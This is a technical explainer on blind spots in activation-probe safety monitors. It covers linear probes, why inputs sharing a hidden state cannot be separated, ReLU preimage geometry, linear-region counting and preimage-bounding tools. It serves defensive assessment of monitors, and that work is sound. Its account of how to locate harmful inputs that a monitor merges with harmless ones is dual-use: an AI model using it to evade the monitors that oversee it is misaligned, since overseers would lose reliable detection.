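# Blind spots in safety monitors that read a neural network's internal states

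## What a monitor of internal states can and cannot tell apart

Activation monitoring is a way of supervising an AI system by examining its neural network's internal state, the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. Many chatbot safety filters instead use a second model to check the text of the user's request or the reply and flag anything that looks dangerous. Two different inputs can produce the same numbers in the part of the network that an activation monitor examines, and the monitor then has to treat them alike. If one input is harmful and the other is not, the monitor has a blind spot.

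### Hidden states, probes and thresholds

A neural network processes its input in a series of steps called layers, each of which computes new numbers from the output of the layer before it. A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each layer then computes one vector (an ordered list of numbers), called a hidden state or activation, for each token position. In the usual chatbot design, a hidden state depends on the token at its own position and all the tokens before it, so the hidden state at the last position can carry information about the entire prompt. A layer's full state consists of its hidden states at all positions. For a prompt of $S$ tokens, with $D$ numbers in each hidden state, the full state is a table with $S$ rows and $D$ columns.

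A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as its input. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the baseline recipe: collect labelled examples, pick a layer, and fit a logistic regression to that layer's activations. The result is a linear probe. It multiplies each coordinate of the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds up the products and an offset $b$, and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

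$$\text{score} = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training finds the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that best reproduce the labels. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to pick out conversations that might lead to serious harm. They used layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight language model. In one test prompt, someone has collected a food delivery through an emergency exit and asks whether that was very wrong. The probe classified the prompt as high-stakes, but switched to low-stakes when the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

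To illustrate such a flip with invented numbers, suppose that a hidden state has only two coordinates and that training produced $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -4$. If the original prompt produces the state $(3, 1)$, the sum is $6 - 1 - 4 = 1$ and the score is 0.73. If the shortened prompt produces $(1, 1)$, the sum is $-3$ and the score is 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor flags only the first prompt.

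Real prompts have many positions, so the designer also needs a rule for turning many hidden states into one score. McKenzie and colleagues tried the last token alone, the mean over all tokens, the maximum, and weighted averages. A probe can also use more than one layer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes both single-layer probes and probes on the concatenated activations of several layers. Here, "monitor" means the whole detector, including the layers and positions it uses, the probe, the aggregation rule and the threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) similarly describes what an operator deploys as a score, a rule for aggregating it and a threshold.

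Developers like these monitors mainly because they add little computation. The model has to compute its hidden states anyway to answer, so only the probe itself is extra, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which describes the work behind the probes Google has put into production. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes use about a million times less computation than language-model monitors. In the illustrative figures of Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a probe adds 0.1% to the computation of the model it guards, while a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size adds 25%. Developers often use a probe as the first stage and a monitor that needs more computation as the second. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes an Anthropic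 system in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which together add roughly 1% to computation. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has cybersecurity safeguards with the same two stages, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*.

There is less evidence that hidden states reveal things that the text does not. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained some monitors on a model's original run and others on replays with the text paraphrased, the formatting changed or a system prompt added. All the monitors predicted how the model had behaved in the original run. Those trained on the original run outperformed the best of those trained on replays by at most 0.014 on AUROC, a measure of ranking quality on which 0.5 is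 chance and 1 is perfect. Anthropic holds that internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than outputs, but the red-teaming figures in its announcement are for the combined system, not the probe alone.

### Why no probe can undo a merge

A monitor is a chain of functions. Write $F_i(x)$ for the full state at layer $i$ on input $x$. The monitor receives some part of it, the reading $R(x)$, which may be everything in the layer or the hidden state at one position. The probe $g$ turns the reading into a score, and the threshold turns the score into an alarm or silence:

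$$x \;\longrightarrow\; F_i(x) \;\longrightarrow\; R(x) \;\longrightarrow\; g(R(x)) \;\longrightarrow\; \text{alarm if } g(R(x)) > \tau.$$

Now take two inputs $x$ and $x'$ that give the same reading. Two lines settle what follows:

$$R(x) = R(x')$$
$$\Rightarrow\; g(R(x)) = g(R(x')) \quad \text{for every function } g.$$

This holds however $g$ is trained. More data, better labels, a lower threshold, or a deep network in place of a weighted sum cannot separate $x$ from $x'$, because $g$ receives the same reading for both and so returns the same value. If the probe involves some randomness, the two inputs still have the same probability of an alarm. The probe can separate them only if the reading or the underlying network changes. A second detector that works from something else, such as the text, can still catch what the first one misses.

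Which prompts a monitor can tell apart depends heavily on how much of a layer it reads. If it reads the full state and two prompts produce the same state, every later layer starts from the same numbers, so the model assigns the same probabilities to its next token after either prompt. The network itself has lost the distinction by that layer. But if the monitor reads only one position out of a thousand, two prompts can match there and differ everywhere else, and the model may act on the difference. This blind spot comes from the monitor's design, and the designer can remove it by having the monitor read more of the layer.

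Information theory has a more general version, the data processing inequality. It concerns mutual information, which measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. No processing of a signal, deterministic or random, can increase the information it carries about something else. Information about an input's true label, harmful or harmless, can therefore only stay the same or fall at each step from input to hidden state, reading, score and alarm.

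Gao applies the idea to the comparison between activations and text. Let $O$ be everything an observer has at the moment of monitoring, $A = f(O)$ the activation that a fixed, deterministic network computes from it, and $Y$ the property to detect. Then $I(Y; A \mid O) = 0$, meaning that the activation adds no information about $Y$ for an observer who already has $O$. The best possible rule that uses $O$ does at least as well as the best possible rule that uses $A$, since it could always begin by computing $A$. This holds for ideal rules, but a real text classifier has limited data and computing power, and a probe may read directly from the hidden state what the classifier would need far more data and computing power to work out. The small advantage that Oldfield and colleagues measured is consistent with this. Gao adds that if $O$ leaves out something that went into the activation, such as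 a system prompt the observer never received, the conclusion no longer holds as stated, and anyone making the comparison has to declare the omission.

Mutual information is an average over the inputs that actually occur, so merging two prompts that ordinary users never type barely lowers it and does not lower test accuracy. The composition argument holds for each pair of prompts separately, however rare, so it is the one for an assessor to use when somebody may be looking for the rare pair on purpose.

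### Three sets of inputs that a monitor treats alike

The preimage of an input, under some function, is the set of all inputs that the function maps to the same value. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, define three preimages for an image classifier. One collects the images with the same activations at a given layer, another the images with the same logits (the raw class scores), and the last the images that end up in the same class. A monitor has the same three levels. For an input $x$ they are:

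- the same hidden state: all $x^*$ with $R(x^*) = R(x)$, where $R$ returns the hidden state, or states, that the monitor reads;
- the same score: all $x^*$ with $g(R(x^*)) = g(R(x))$;
- the same decision: all $x^*$ whose scores fall on the same side of $\tau$ as the score of $x$.

Each set lies inside the next:

$$\text{same hidden state} \;\subseteq\; \text{same score} \;\subseteq\; \text{same decision}.$$

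A monitor gives identical states the same score and makes the same decision for identical scores. But different states can also get the same score, and different scores can lead to the same decision. With the two-coordinate probe from the emergency-exit example, the states $(3,1)$ and $(4,3)$ both give the sum 1 and the score 0.73. The state $(5,1)$ gives the sum 5 and the score 0.99, and it sets off the same alarm as the other two.

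The largest of the three sets is always enormous, which is not a fault in itself. Even a perfect detector of weapons recipes would put every harmless prompt into a single set, the one with no alarm. An assessor can use the levels to work out which part of the monitor needs repair. If a harmful and a harmless input share only the decision, a different threshold can separate them, though it may raise more false alarms. In one of Gao's tests, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 detected none of 38 unsafe cases at the threshold set for 5% false alarms. If the two inputs share the score, no threshold can separate them, and the probe has to change. If they share the hidden state, no probe that reads that state can separate them either.

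The innermost set contains more than $x$ only if the map from inputs to readings is not injective, meaning it sends at least two different inputs to the same reading. Jacobsen and colleagues name two ordinary causes: subsampling, where a layer throws away part of its input, and activation functions such as the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and so makes $-1$ and $-5$ indistinguishable.

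### One misclassified image, two descriptions

Whether merging inputs does harm depends on their true labels, so the definitions need a source for those labels. Jacobsen and colleagues call this source the oracle, $o$. It may be a human or the unknown correct function that the classifier is supposed to learn. They define two kinds of failure in terms of $o$ and the classifier's decision, $D$.

A perturbation-based adversarial example, the familiar kind, is an input $x^*$ that an algorithm makes from a starting input $x$ so that the classifier's decision changes, $D(x^*) \neq D(x)$, and is wrong, $D(x^*) \neq o(x^*)$. The classifier reacts to a change it should have ignored. The change is usually too small to matter to a human viewer, and researchers often cap its size at some $\varepsilon$.

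In an invariance-based adversarial example, by contrast, $x^*$ and $x$ give the same value of $G$, $G(x^*) = G(x)$, but the oracle gives them different labels, $o(x^*) \neq o(x)$. The function $G$ can be the network up to some layer, its logits or its final decision. The classifier does not respond to a difference that it should. Jacobsen and colleagues constructed such images for classifiers of handwritten digits and of photographs.

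One and the same image can fit both descriptions. Imagine a picture $x^*$ that any person would call a 3 and that a classifier labels 8. Compare it first with a clean picture of a 3, $x_1$, which the classifier gets right. Between $x_1$ and $x^*$ the true label has stayed put and the decision has moved:

$$o(x^*) = o(x_1), \qquad D(x^*) \neq D(x_1).$$

That makes $x^*$ a perturbation-based example. Now compare it with a clean picture of an 8, $x_2$, which the classifier also gets right. The decision has stayed put and the true label has moved:

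$$o(x^*) \neq o(x_2), \qquad D(x^*) = D(x_2).$$

Relative to $x_2$, $x^*$ is an invariance-based example. Switching the reference point works as long as there is no limit on how far $x^*$ can be from the reference picture, because a picture within $\varepsilon$ of $x_1$ may be far from $x_2$. It also works only for the network's decisions. To be an invariance-based example at a hidden layer, $x^*$ would have to match the activations of $x_2$ exactly, and most misclassified pictures will not.

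For a safety monitor, $x^*$ is a harmful request that sets off no alarm. One way to look for it is to start from a request the monitor catches, $x_1$, and alter it a little. Another is to start from a harmless request, $x_2$, and look for harmful ones with the same reading. Only the second search directly tests how far different requests produce the same reading.

The oracle is harder to define for a monitor than for pictures of digits. Gao's list of possible targets includes both properties of the input and the model's future behaviour, and whether a merge counts as a failure can depend on which target is chosen. For example, two prompts with the same full state may differ in whether a person would call them dangerous, but the model must give them the same next-token probabilities.

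### What an assessor has to find out

An assessor first needs to know which layers and positions the monitor reads, and at which point in the layer's computation. These details affect which states the monitor can tell apart. For example, McKenzie and colleagues took activations from before the normalisation step, which rescales each hidden state to a standard length. A probe placed after that step could not distinguish two states that differ only in length.

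A monitor that reads only the hidden state cannot distinguish two different inputs with exactly the same state, which form a collision. It can also have trouble distinguishing inputs whose states are merely close. A linear probe's sums for two states $h$ and $h'$ differ by at most $\lVert w \rVert \, \lVert h - h' \rVert$, where $w$ is the probe's weight vector, so inputs with very close states get almost the same score unless the weights are very large. The set of inputs whose states lie within a stated distance of a given state is a near-preimage, and any claim about its size has to include that distance.

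If the reading does not merge any inputs, even approximately, the assessor can stop examining it and attribute whatever the monitor misses to its probe or threshold. If the reading does merge inputs, the assessor needs the oracle to determine whether they differ in the property the monitor is supposed to detect, or only in details the monitor should ignore, such as spelling and word order.

Whether an attacker could use the difference depends on the input. A harmful input is of little use if it exists only as a list of numbers that no text or picture produces, if attackers lack the access or computing power to find it, or if the model no longer gives a harmful answer to it.

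## Working out which inputs a ReLU network merges

An assessor can compute which inputs to a ReLU network produce the same hidden state as a given input. With one layer, this takes linear algebra and linear programming (a standard method for optimising under linear constraints). With several layers, the same calculation works within each small region of the input space, but there are usually far too many regions to check.

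### One layer gives equations and inequalities

A ReLU layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $A$, adds a bias vector $b$ and replaces every negative result with zero:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + b).$$

Each row $a_i$ of $A$ belongs to one neuron. Suppose an assessor knows the output $y$ and wants every input that produces it. The method of Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, is to treat active and inactive neurons separately. An active neuron has a positive output, which equals its sum $a_i \cdot x + b_i$, so the output fixes the sum exactly. An inactive neuron has output zero, and its sum could be any number at or below zero. The preimage of $y$ is the set of all $x$ that satisfy

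$$a_i \cdot x + b_i = y_i \ \text{ for active neurons}, \qquad a_i \cdot x + b_i \le 0 \ \text{ for inactive neurons}.$$

Each equation removes one dimension from the set, unless it already follows from the others. Each inequality cuts the set off at a flat boundary.

For example, a layer with two inputs, three neurons and no bias might have a weight matrix with rows $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. Its neurons then compute the sums $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$.

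| Input | Output | Conditions on other inputs | Preimage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,3)$ | $(2,3,5)$ | $x_1 = 2,\ x_2 = 3,\ x_1 + x_2 = 5$ | the point $(2,3)$ |
| $(2,-3)$ | $(2,0,0)$ | $x_1 = 2,\ x_2 \le 0,\ x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ | the ray from $(2,-2)$ straight down |
| $(-1,-1)$ | $(0,0,0)$ | $x_1 \le 0,\ x_2 \le 0,\ x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ | the quarter-plane where neither coordinate is positive |

A monitor that reads this layer can distinguish $(2,3)$ from every other input, but not $(2,-3)$ from $(2,-300)$. The weights are the same in all three rows of the table, so the assessor has to work out the size of the preimage separately for each input.

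A preimage can also have positive area and still be bounded. Let the rows be $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,-1)$, with biases $0$, $0$ and $-1$. All three neurons are inactive when $x_2 \le 0$, $x_1 \le 0$ and $x_1 + x_2 \ge -1$. These conditions enclose a triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$ and area $1/2$, and the layer maps the whole triangle to the all-zero output. Inputs further down and to the left switch the third neuron on.

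### A point, a bounded set or an unbounded one

An assessor can look for directions in which $x$ can move without changing the output. Any such direction $d$ must satisfy $a_i \cdot d = 0$ for every active row $a_i$, so it lies in the null space of the active rows. If $x$ has $n$ coordinates and the active rows have rank $n$, the null space contains only the zero vector and the preimage is a single point. Otherwise the null space has $k = n - \text{rank}$ dimensions, and the inactive neurons determine how far the preimage extends along them.

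As the input moves in a null-space direction $d$, each inactive neuron's sum changes at the rate $a_i \cdot d$. If the rate is positive for some neuron, that neuron eventually switches on and the output changes. If no rate is positive, the input can keep moving forever without changing the output. The preimage is therefore bounded exactly when every non-zero direction in the null space raises the sum of at least one inactive neuron.

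Behrmann and colleagues call a matrix with this property omnidirectional. If $\bar{A}$ denotes the inactive rows expressed in the $k$ coordinates of the null space, then $\bar{A}$ is omnidirectional if $\bar{A}d \le 0$ holds only for $d = 0$. Geometrically, at least one row of $\bar{A}$ lies strictly on each side of every hyperplane through the origin. Equivalently, the origin lies strictly inside the convex hull of the rows, the smallest convex set that contains them all. This requires at least $k+1$ rows.

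In the triangle example, no neuron is active, so the null space is the whole plane. The rows $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,-1)$ add up to zero, so the origin is at the centre of their hull and the preimage is bounded. For the quarter-plane, the rows $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ all lie on the same side of the origin, and the preimage is unbounded in the direction $(-1,-1)$. For the ray, the null space is the vertical axis. The inactive rows $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ both become 1 there, so their hull is the single point 1 and does not contain 0. A fourth neuron with row $(0,-1)$ and bias $-5$ would add $-1$, extending the hull from $-1$ to $1$ and shortening the ray to a segment from $(2,-2)$ to $(2,-5)$.

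Inequalities can also reduce the preimage to a point. If the fourth neuron has bias $-2$ instead, it requires $x_2 \ge -2$ while the third requires $x_2 \le -2$, which leaves only $(2,-2)$. This depends on the two boundaries coinciding exactly, so with a slightly different bias the preimage would no longer be a single point. Behrmann and colleagues conclude that, in practice, a preimage is a single point only when the active neurons supply enough equations.

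Their test for a given output runs as follows:

1. Compute the rank of the active rows. If it equals $n$, the preimage is a single point.
2. Otherwise, find an orthonormal basis of the null space and express the inactive rows in it, which gives $\bar{A}$.
3. If there are $k$ or fewer inactive neurons, the preimage is unbounded.
4. If there are more, use a linear program to look for weights $\alpha_i \ge 0$ that add up to 1 and satisfy $\sum_i \alpha_i \bar{a}_i = 0$. If such weights exist, the preimage is bounded; if not, it is unbounded.

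The final step assumes that the origin does not lie on the edge of the hull. A pruned neuron can break this assumption. If all its weights are zero, its row is the origin, and the program has a solution with that row's $\alpha_i$ equal to 1 and the others equal to 0, even when the preimage is unbounded. The assessor can avoid this error by requiring $\alpha_i \ge 1$ for every row, dropping the condition that the $\alpha_i$ add up to 1, and checking that $\bar{A}$ has rank $k$. This version follows from a theorem that Behrmann and colleagues use in their proof.

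The test is fast because it finds only the type of preimage. Listing all the corners for a fully connected layer takes time exponential in the number of dimensions, as Carlsson (2019) notes in *Geometry of Deep Convolutional Networks*.

There is a simple formula when the layer has as many neurons as inputs and $A$ is invertible. Let $x^*$ be the input for which $Ax^* + b = y$, and let $a_i^*$ be the $i$-th column of $A^{-1}$. In the form that Vallin, Larsson and Larson (2023), in *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers*, derive from Carlsson's work, the preimage is

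$$\Big\{\, x^* - \sum_{i\ \text{inactive}} \alpha_i a_i^* \ :\ \alpha_i \ge 0 \,\Big\}.$$

The inputs that produce an output with $p$ zeros form an unbounded, $p$-dimensional cone. The neurons' boundaries divide the input space into $2^n$ full-dimensional sectors, and the layer maps every sector to fewer dimensions except the one where all neurons are active. With 20 neurons, it preserves only one of about a million sectors, though real inputs may be concentrated in a few sectors.

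All of this depends on the ReLU. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero, is injective, so a layer that uses it merges inputs only where $A$ does. Behrmann and colleagues caution that such functions only replace exact merging with states that are very close together.

### What the test found on handwritten digits

Behrmann and colleagues tried the test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images with 784 pixels each. They trained a network with two hidden layers, of 3,500 and 784 neurons, and ten outputs. They chose 3,500 so that roughly 784 first-layer neurons would be active for a typical image, about the number of equations needed to determine 784 pixels.

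When 784 or more neurons were active, the preimage was assumed to be a single point. With between 723 and 784 active neurons, some test images had bounded preimages and others had unbounded ones. With fewer than 723, all the preimages were unbounded. So even the output of a layer with more than four times as many neurons as pixels did not uniquely determine every test image.

With 723 active neurons, at least 61 dimensions remain free, and the 2,777 inactive neurons could bound them. In the researchers' first experiments, however, preimages were bounded only where the active neurons had already fixed the image so closely that any remaining change was imperceptible. With a layer of 100 neurons, which leaves at least 684 dimensions free, the researchers found visibly different digits with identical activations.

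### Why volume is a poor measure of an exact preimage

A set has zero volume if its points must satisfy even one equation. The ray in the two-input example has infinite length but no area. In a single layer, only the all-zero output can have a preimage with positive volume. For an MNIST image with 700 active neurons, the preimage has at least 84 dimensions but zero volume in the 784-dimensional space of images. When Behrmann and colleagues describe a preimage as having finite volume, they mean that it is bounded within the null space.

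Random sampling is therefore no use for finding exact collisions, because a randomly drawn image has probability zero of landing in such a set. An assessor who drew a billion images and found no collision would learn almost nothing about the preimage.

Two other quantities are more informative. The dimension $k$ is the number of independent directions in which the input can change. The extent is how far it can change in a given direction $c$. The assessor can find the extent by using linear programs to maximise and minimise $c \cdot x$ over the preimage. The assessor can also add the input's natural limits, such as pixel values between 0 and 1, to these programs as further inequalities. Every preimage is then bounded, and what matters is how much of the permitted range it covers. If the inputs in the two-input example must lie between $-5$ and $5$, the ray becomes a segment of length 3 and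 the quarter-plane becomes a square with sides of length 5.

Volume becomes meaningful again for near-preimages, since allowing even a small tolerance gives the set some thickness.

### Several layers: one matrix in each region

The list of which neurons in a network are active for an input is its activation pattern. All inputs with the same pattern form a region with flat walls, and inside it each ReLU either passes its number through or outputs zero. Each ReLU step then acts as a diagonal matrix $D^l$, with a 1 for every active neuron in layer $l$ and a 0 for every inactive one. Multiplying everything together gives a single matrix for the region $P$:

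$$F(x) = A_P x + b_P, \qquad A_P = A^L D^{L-1} A^{L-1} \cdots D^1 A^1.$$

If the monitor takes its reading after the ReLU of layer $L$, one more diagonal matrix $D^L$ goes on the left. Within the region, the inputs that share a state with $x$ are those that can be reached from $x$ along the null space of $A_P$ without crossing a wall:

$$\{\, x + d \ :\ A_P d = 0 \,\} \cap P.$$

The rank of $A_P$ cannot exceed the number of active neurons in any ReLU layer the signal has passed through. If one layer has only 50 active neurons for some input, at least $n - 50$ directions are free, however wide the other layers are.

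The preimage usually continues on the other side of a wall. If we add a second layer to the first two-input example, with a single neuron that sums the first two outputs, the input $(2,3)$ gives 5. Where both coordinates are positive, the network computes $x_1 + x_2$, so its matrix is $(1,1)$ and its null space runs in the direction $(1,-1)$. The preimage in this region is the segment from $(5,0)$ to $(0,5)$. Where $x_1 > 0$ and $x_2 \le 0$, the network computes $x_1$ alone, and the preimage continues straight down from $(5,0)$. Where $x_1 \le 0$ and $x_2 > 0$, it continues to the left from $(0,5)$. The whole preimage is a bent line that extends infinitely in both directions, although the first layer alone merges $(2,3)$ with no other input.

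In general, the full preimage is a union over all regions $Q$:

$$F^{-1}(F(x)) = \bigcup_Q \{\, x' \in Q \ :\ A_Q x' + b_Q = F(x) \,\}.$$

The set of inputs that give the same output can consist of pieces that don't touch. For example, a network with one input, two ReLU neurons with weights $1$ and $-1$, and an output that adds them computes $|x|$. The null space contains only zero on both sides of the origin, yet $3$ and $-3$ give the same output. An assessor who checked only the rank at $x = 3$ would miss this collision.

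The same example shows why analysing the layers one at a time can also overstate the merging. Taken alone, the second layer merges $(3,0)$, $(0,3)$ and $(1,2)$, but the first layer never produces $(1,2)$.

The calculation is practical in small networks for the region that contains a given input. Behrmann and colleagues obtained $A_P$ by backpropagation for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They then computed its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches or shrinks a set of perpendicular directions. Computing all of them takes a lot of computation, so the researchers chose a small network and small pictures. For large networks that work on full-sized photographs, they would have to restrict the analysis of the early layers to a window of the image. The number of non-zero singular values is the rank. Over 50 test images, the median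 rank fell sharply at the sixth convolutional layer, where the convolution skips positions to shrink the picture. In a narrower network, it had already fallen at the fifth. The number of merged directions can therefore change abruptly from one layer to the next, so an assessor should compute it at the layer the monitor reads.

### How many regions there are

With $N$ neurons there are $2^N$ conceivable activation patterns, but many cannot occur. In the triangle example, the boundaries of the three neurons divide the plane into 7 regions, one fewer than the 8 conceivable patterns, because no input activates all three neurons at once.

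Early theoretical work concentrated on the largest number of regions an architecture could produce, which grows exponentially with depth. In 2019 there came a result about typical networks. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that, under mild conditions on random weights and biases, the average number of regions per unit volume of input space is at most

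$$\frac{(T N)^{n}}{n!},$$

where $n$ is the input dimension, $N \ge n$, and $T$ is a constant that depends on the sizes of the gradients and the spread of the biases. Depth does not appear in the formula.

They also counted regions on two-dimensional slices through the input space of MNIST networks. A network with $N$ neurons began with about $N^2/2$ regions, and the count changed little during training. For three layers of 20 neurons, that is about 1,800 regions, compared with some $10^{18}$ conceivable on/off patterns. Their explanation is that many regions would require neurons' sums to cross zero repeatedly as the input moves along a line, switching the neurons on and off. This takes either very large gradients or very well coordinated ones. Standard initialisation makes both unlikely, and gradient-based training seems to have difficulty producing them.

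Even so, there can be far too many regions to list. For the MNIST network that Behrmann and colleagues tested, which has 4,284 hidden neurons and 784 input pixels, $N^n/n!$ is about $10^{917}$, though this is far below the $10^{1290}$ conceivable patterns.

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that even counting a ReLU network's linear regions is hard. They also found six conflicting definitions of a region in use. One of their example networks, with six hidden neurons, has 7, 5, 4 or 3 regions depending on the definition. Defining regions by activation pattern is the natural choice for preimages, because the pattern fixes the matrix at every layer.

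Counting a ReLU network's linear regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one linear region is NP-hard. No polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the number of regions to within an exponential factor, unless standard assumptions about computation are wrong.

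These results make it much easier to show that a blind spot is large than that it is small. The region containing $x$ is defined by one linear inequality per neuron, so an assessor can find the piece of the preimage inside it without searching other regions. The size of that piece is a lower bound on the size of the whole preimage. Ruling out pieces in other regions may require searching too many of them to be practical.

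An assessor can also follow the preimage from region to region. In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) proved that, barring exceptional weights, a region has on average at most $2n$ neighbours, where $n$ is the number of inputs, regardless of the network's width and depth. With 784 pixels, that average is at most 1,568. In their experiments, regions that contained data tended to have more neighbours than empty ones. They also proved that the shortest route between any two regions crosses at most $(m+1)^\ell$ walls, where $m$ is the largest layer width and $\ell$ the depth. With two layers of 100 neurons, the limit is 10,201. Each step of the search is therefore manageable, but the number of steps may not be. The search would also never get from $3$ to $-3$ in the $|x|$ example, because it follows only connected pieces.

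### The size of regions near real data

The local piece of a preimage extends farther when the walls are farther from the inputs that matter. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) measured regions on two-dimensional slices, each passing through three images from different classes. They compared networks trained on labels with self-supervised ones, which learn without labels, for instance by matching altered copies of the same image.

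On MNIST, an ordinary classifier had 12,817 regions with a mean area of 0.12. SimCLR, a self-supervised method, had 4,297 with a mean area of 0.34, and was 84% accurate, compared with 88% for the classifier. On FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the difference was larger, with 78,178 regions for the classifier and 8,080 for SimCLR. But another self-supervised method, MoCo, had 35,996, not far below the roughly 41,000 for two methods that used labels. The training method clearly affects region size, but whether it uses labels does not by itself determine that size. A slice also shows only two of 784 dimensions, and the null space at an image will rarely align with it.

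Training also moves the walls. Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, counted how often neurons switched on or off along straight lines between data points in a breast-cancer data set. After training, neurons switched less often between points of the same class and more often between points of different classes. An assessor would want this pattern, because the regions become larger where merging inputs is harmless. But as the bent line showed, inputs on opposite sides of a wall can still share a hidden state, so counting switches cannot replace calculating the preimage.

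Dimension and extent, the two measures of size, may also be linked. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2025) define a network's local rank as the average rank, over the data, of the matrices that map small changes in the input to changes in a hidden layer. They prove bounds that connect a low local rank with a low density of linear regions near the data. Since a matrix of low rank has a large null space, and region boundaries are farther away where the density is low, a network that compresses its inputs into a few features may merge inputs along more directions and over longer distances.

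### Bounding the volume with PREMAP

Exact preimages have zero volume, but the set of inputs that lead to the same decision usually has positive volume. With a linear probe, the hidden states that raise no alarm lie on one side of a hyperplane. A near-preimage can also have positive volume, for example when each coordinate of the hidden state may vary slightly. Both are preimages of sets defined by linear inequalities, and *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for such preimages.

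PREMAP takes a box of permitted inputs and a target set of outputs. It produces one collection of polytopes that lies entirely inside the preimage and another that covers all of it. For each neuron, it first finds a range for the sum. If the range includes both positive and negative numbers, the method encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. For a sum between $-1$ and $3$, the upper line is $0.75(z+1)$ and the lower line is $\alpha z$, for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Passing these lines through the network gives linear bounds on the output. If the target condition is $g(x) \ge 0$, the bounds have the form

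$$\underline{a} \cdot x + \underline{b} \;\le\; g(x) \;\le\; \overline{a} \cdot x + \overline{b}.$$

An input is certainly in the preimage if the lower bound there is at least zero, and certainly outside it if the upper bound is negative. To narrow the gap between the bounds, PREMAP splits the box in two, either along an input coordinate or by whether a chosen neuron is active, and computes new bounds for each part. Splitting by neuron removes the approximation for that neuron and works better when there are many input coordinates. PREMAP is a selective version of the search through regions, and it can stop at any time with a valid answer.

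Membership in the polytopes is guaranteed, but their volume is estimated from random samples. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents PREMAP2, a faster version that adds confidence intervals. With 2,000 samples, the intervals were less than one percentage point wide in most tests.

For a small parking-task network with two inputs and two layers of 10 neurons, an exact method took an average of 3,175 seconds to compute the preimage, while PREMAP covered about 95% of it with polytopes in 1.1 seconds. For controllers with two layers of 64 or 256 neurons, PREMAP reached 75% coverage in 13 to 590 seconds. Zhang and colleagues also tested an MNIST classifier with six layers of 100 neurons. When every pixel could change by up to 0.09, PREMAP reached 75% coverage in about six minutes. When a $4 \times 4$ patch in the centre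 could take any values, it covered only 43% after more than eight minutes.

To apply this to a monitor, an assessor could take a box of inputs known to be harmful and compute an outer bound on the part that raises no alarm. If that bound were small, the monitor would catch nearly all of the box by volume, but an attacker might still find inputs that it misses. In 784 dimensions, increasing the permitted change per pixel from 0.06 to 0.07 multiplies the volume of the box by about $10^{52}$, so even a tiny fraction of the volume can contain a great variety of inputs.

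The other limitation is network size. Björklund and colleagues tested PREMAP2 on networks with three dense layers of 300 neurons and on convolutional networks with three convolutional layers and one dense layer, all far smaller than a language model. The images had $32 \times 32$ pixels, only a patch of $3 \times 3$ to $6 \times 6$ pixels could change, and each run had a ten-minute limit.

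## How wide a layer must be to keep inputs apart

The preimage test for a single layer checks one input at a time. An assessor would rather know that the layer gives every input a different hidden state, which a ReLU layer can do only if it has enough neurons. With random weights, it needs about 6.7 neurons per input coordinate. Even a layer that wide can give two very different inputs almost the same hidden state.

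### Every direction must activate enough neurons

Consider a layer with $n$ inputs, $m$ neurons and no biases, whose weights are independent draws from a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Developers often initialise networks in roughly this way. Multiplying an input by a positive number does not change which neurons are active, so only its direction $u$ matters. With probability 1, the layer is injective exactly when every direction activates at least $n$ neurons:

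$$\min_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \#\{\, i : w_i \cdot u > 0 \,\} \;\ge\; n,$$

where $w_i$ is the row of weights belonging to neuron $i$. There is a short proof in Xie (2026), in *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer*.

If some direction activates fewer than $n$ neurons, the weight rows of those neurons have rank below $n$. The input can then move a little along the null space of those rows without changing the output, so the layer has a collision, meaning two different inputs give the same output.

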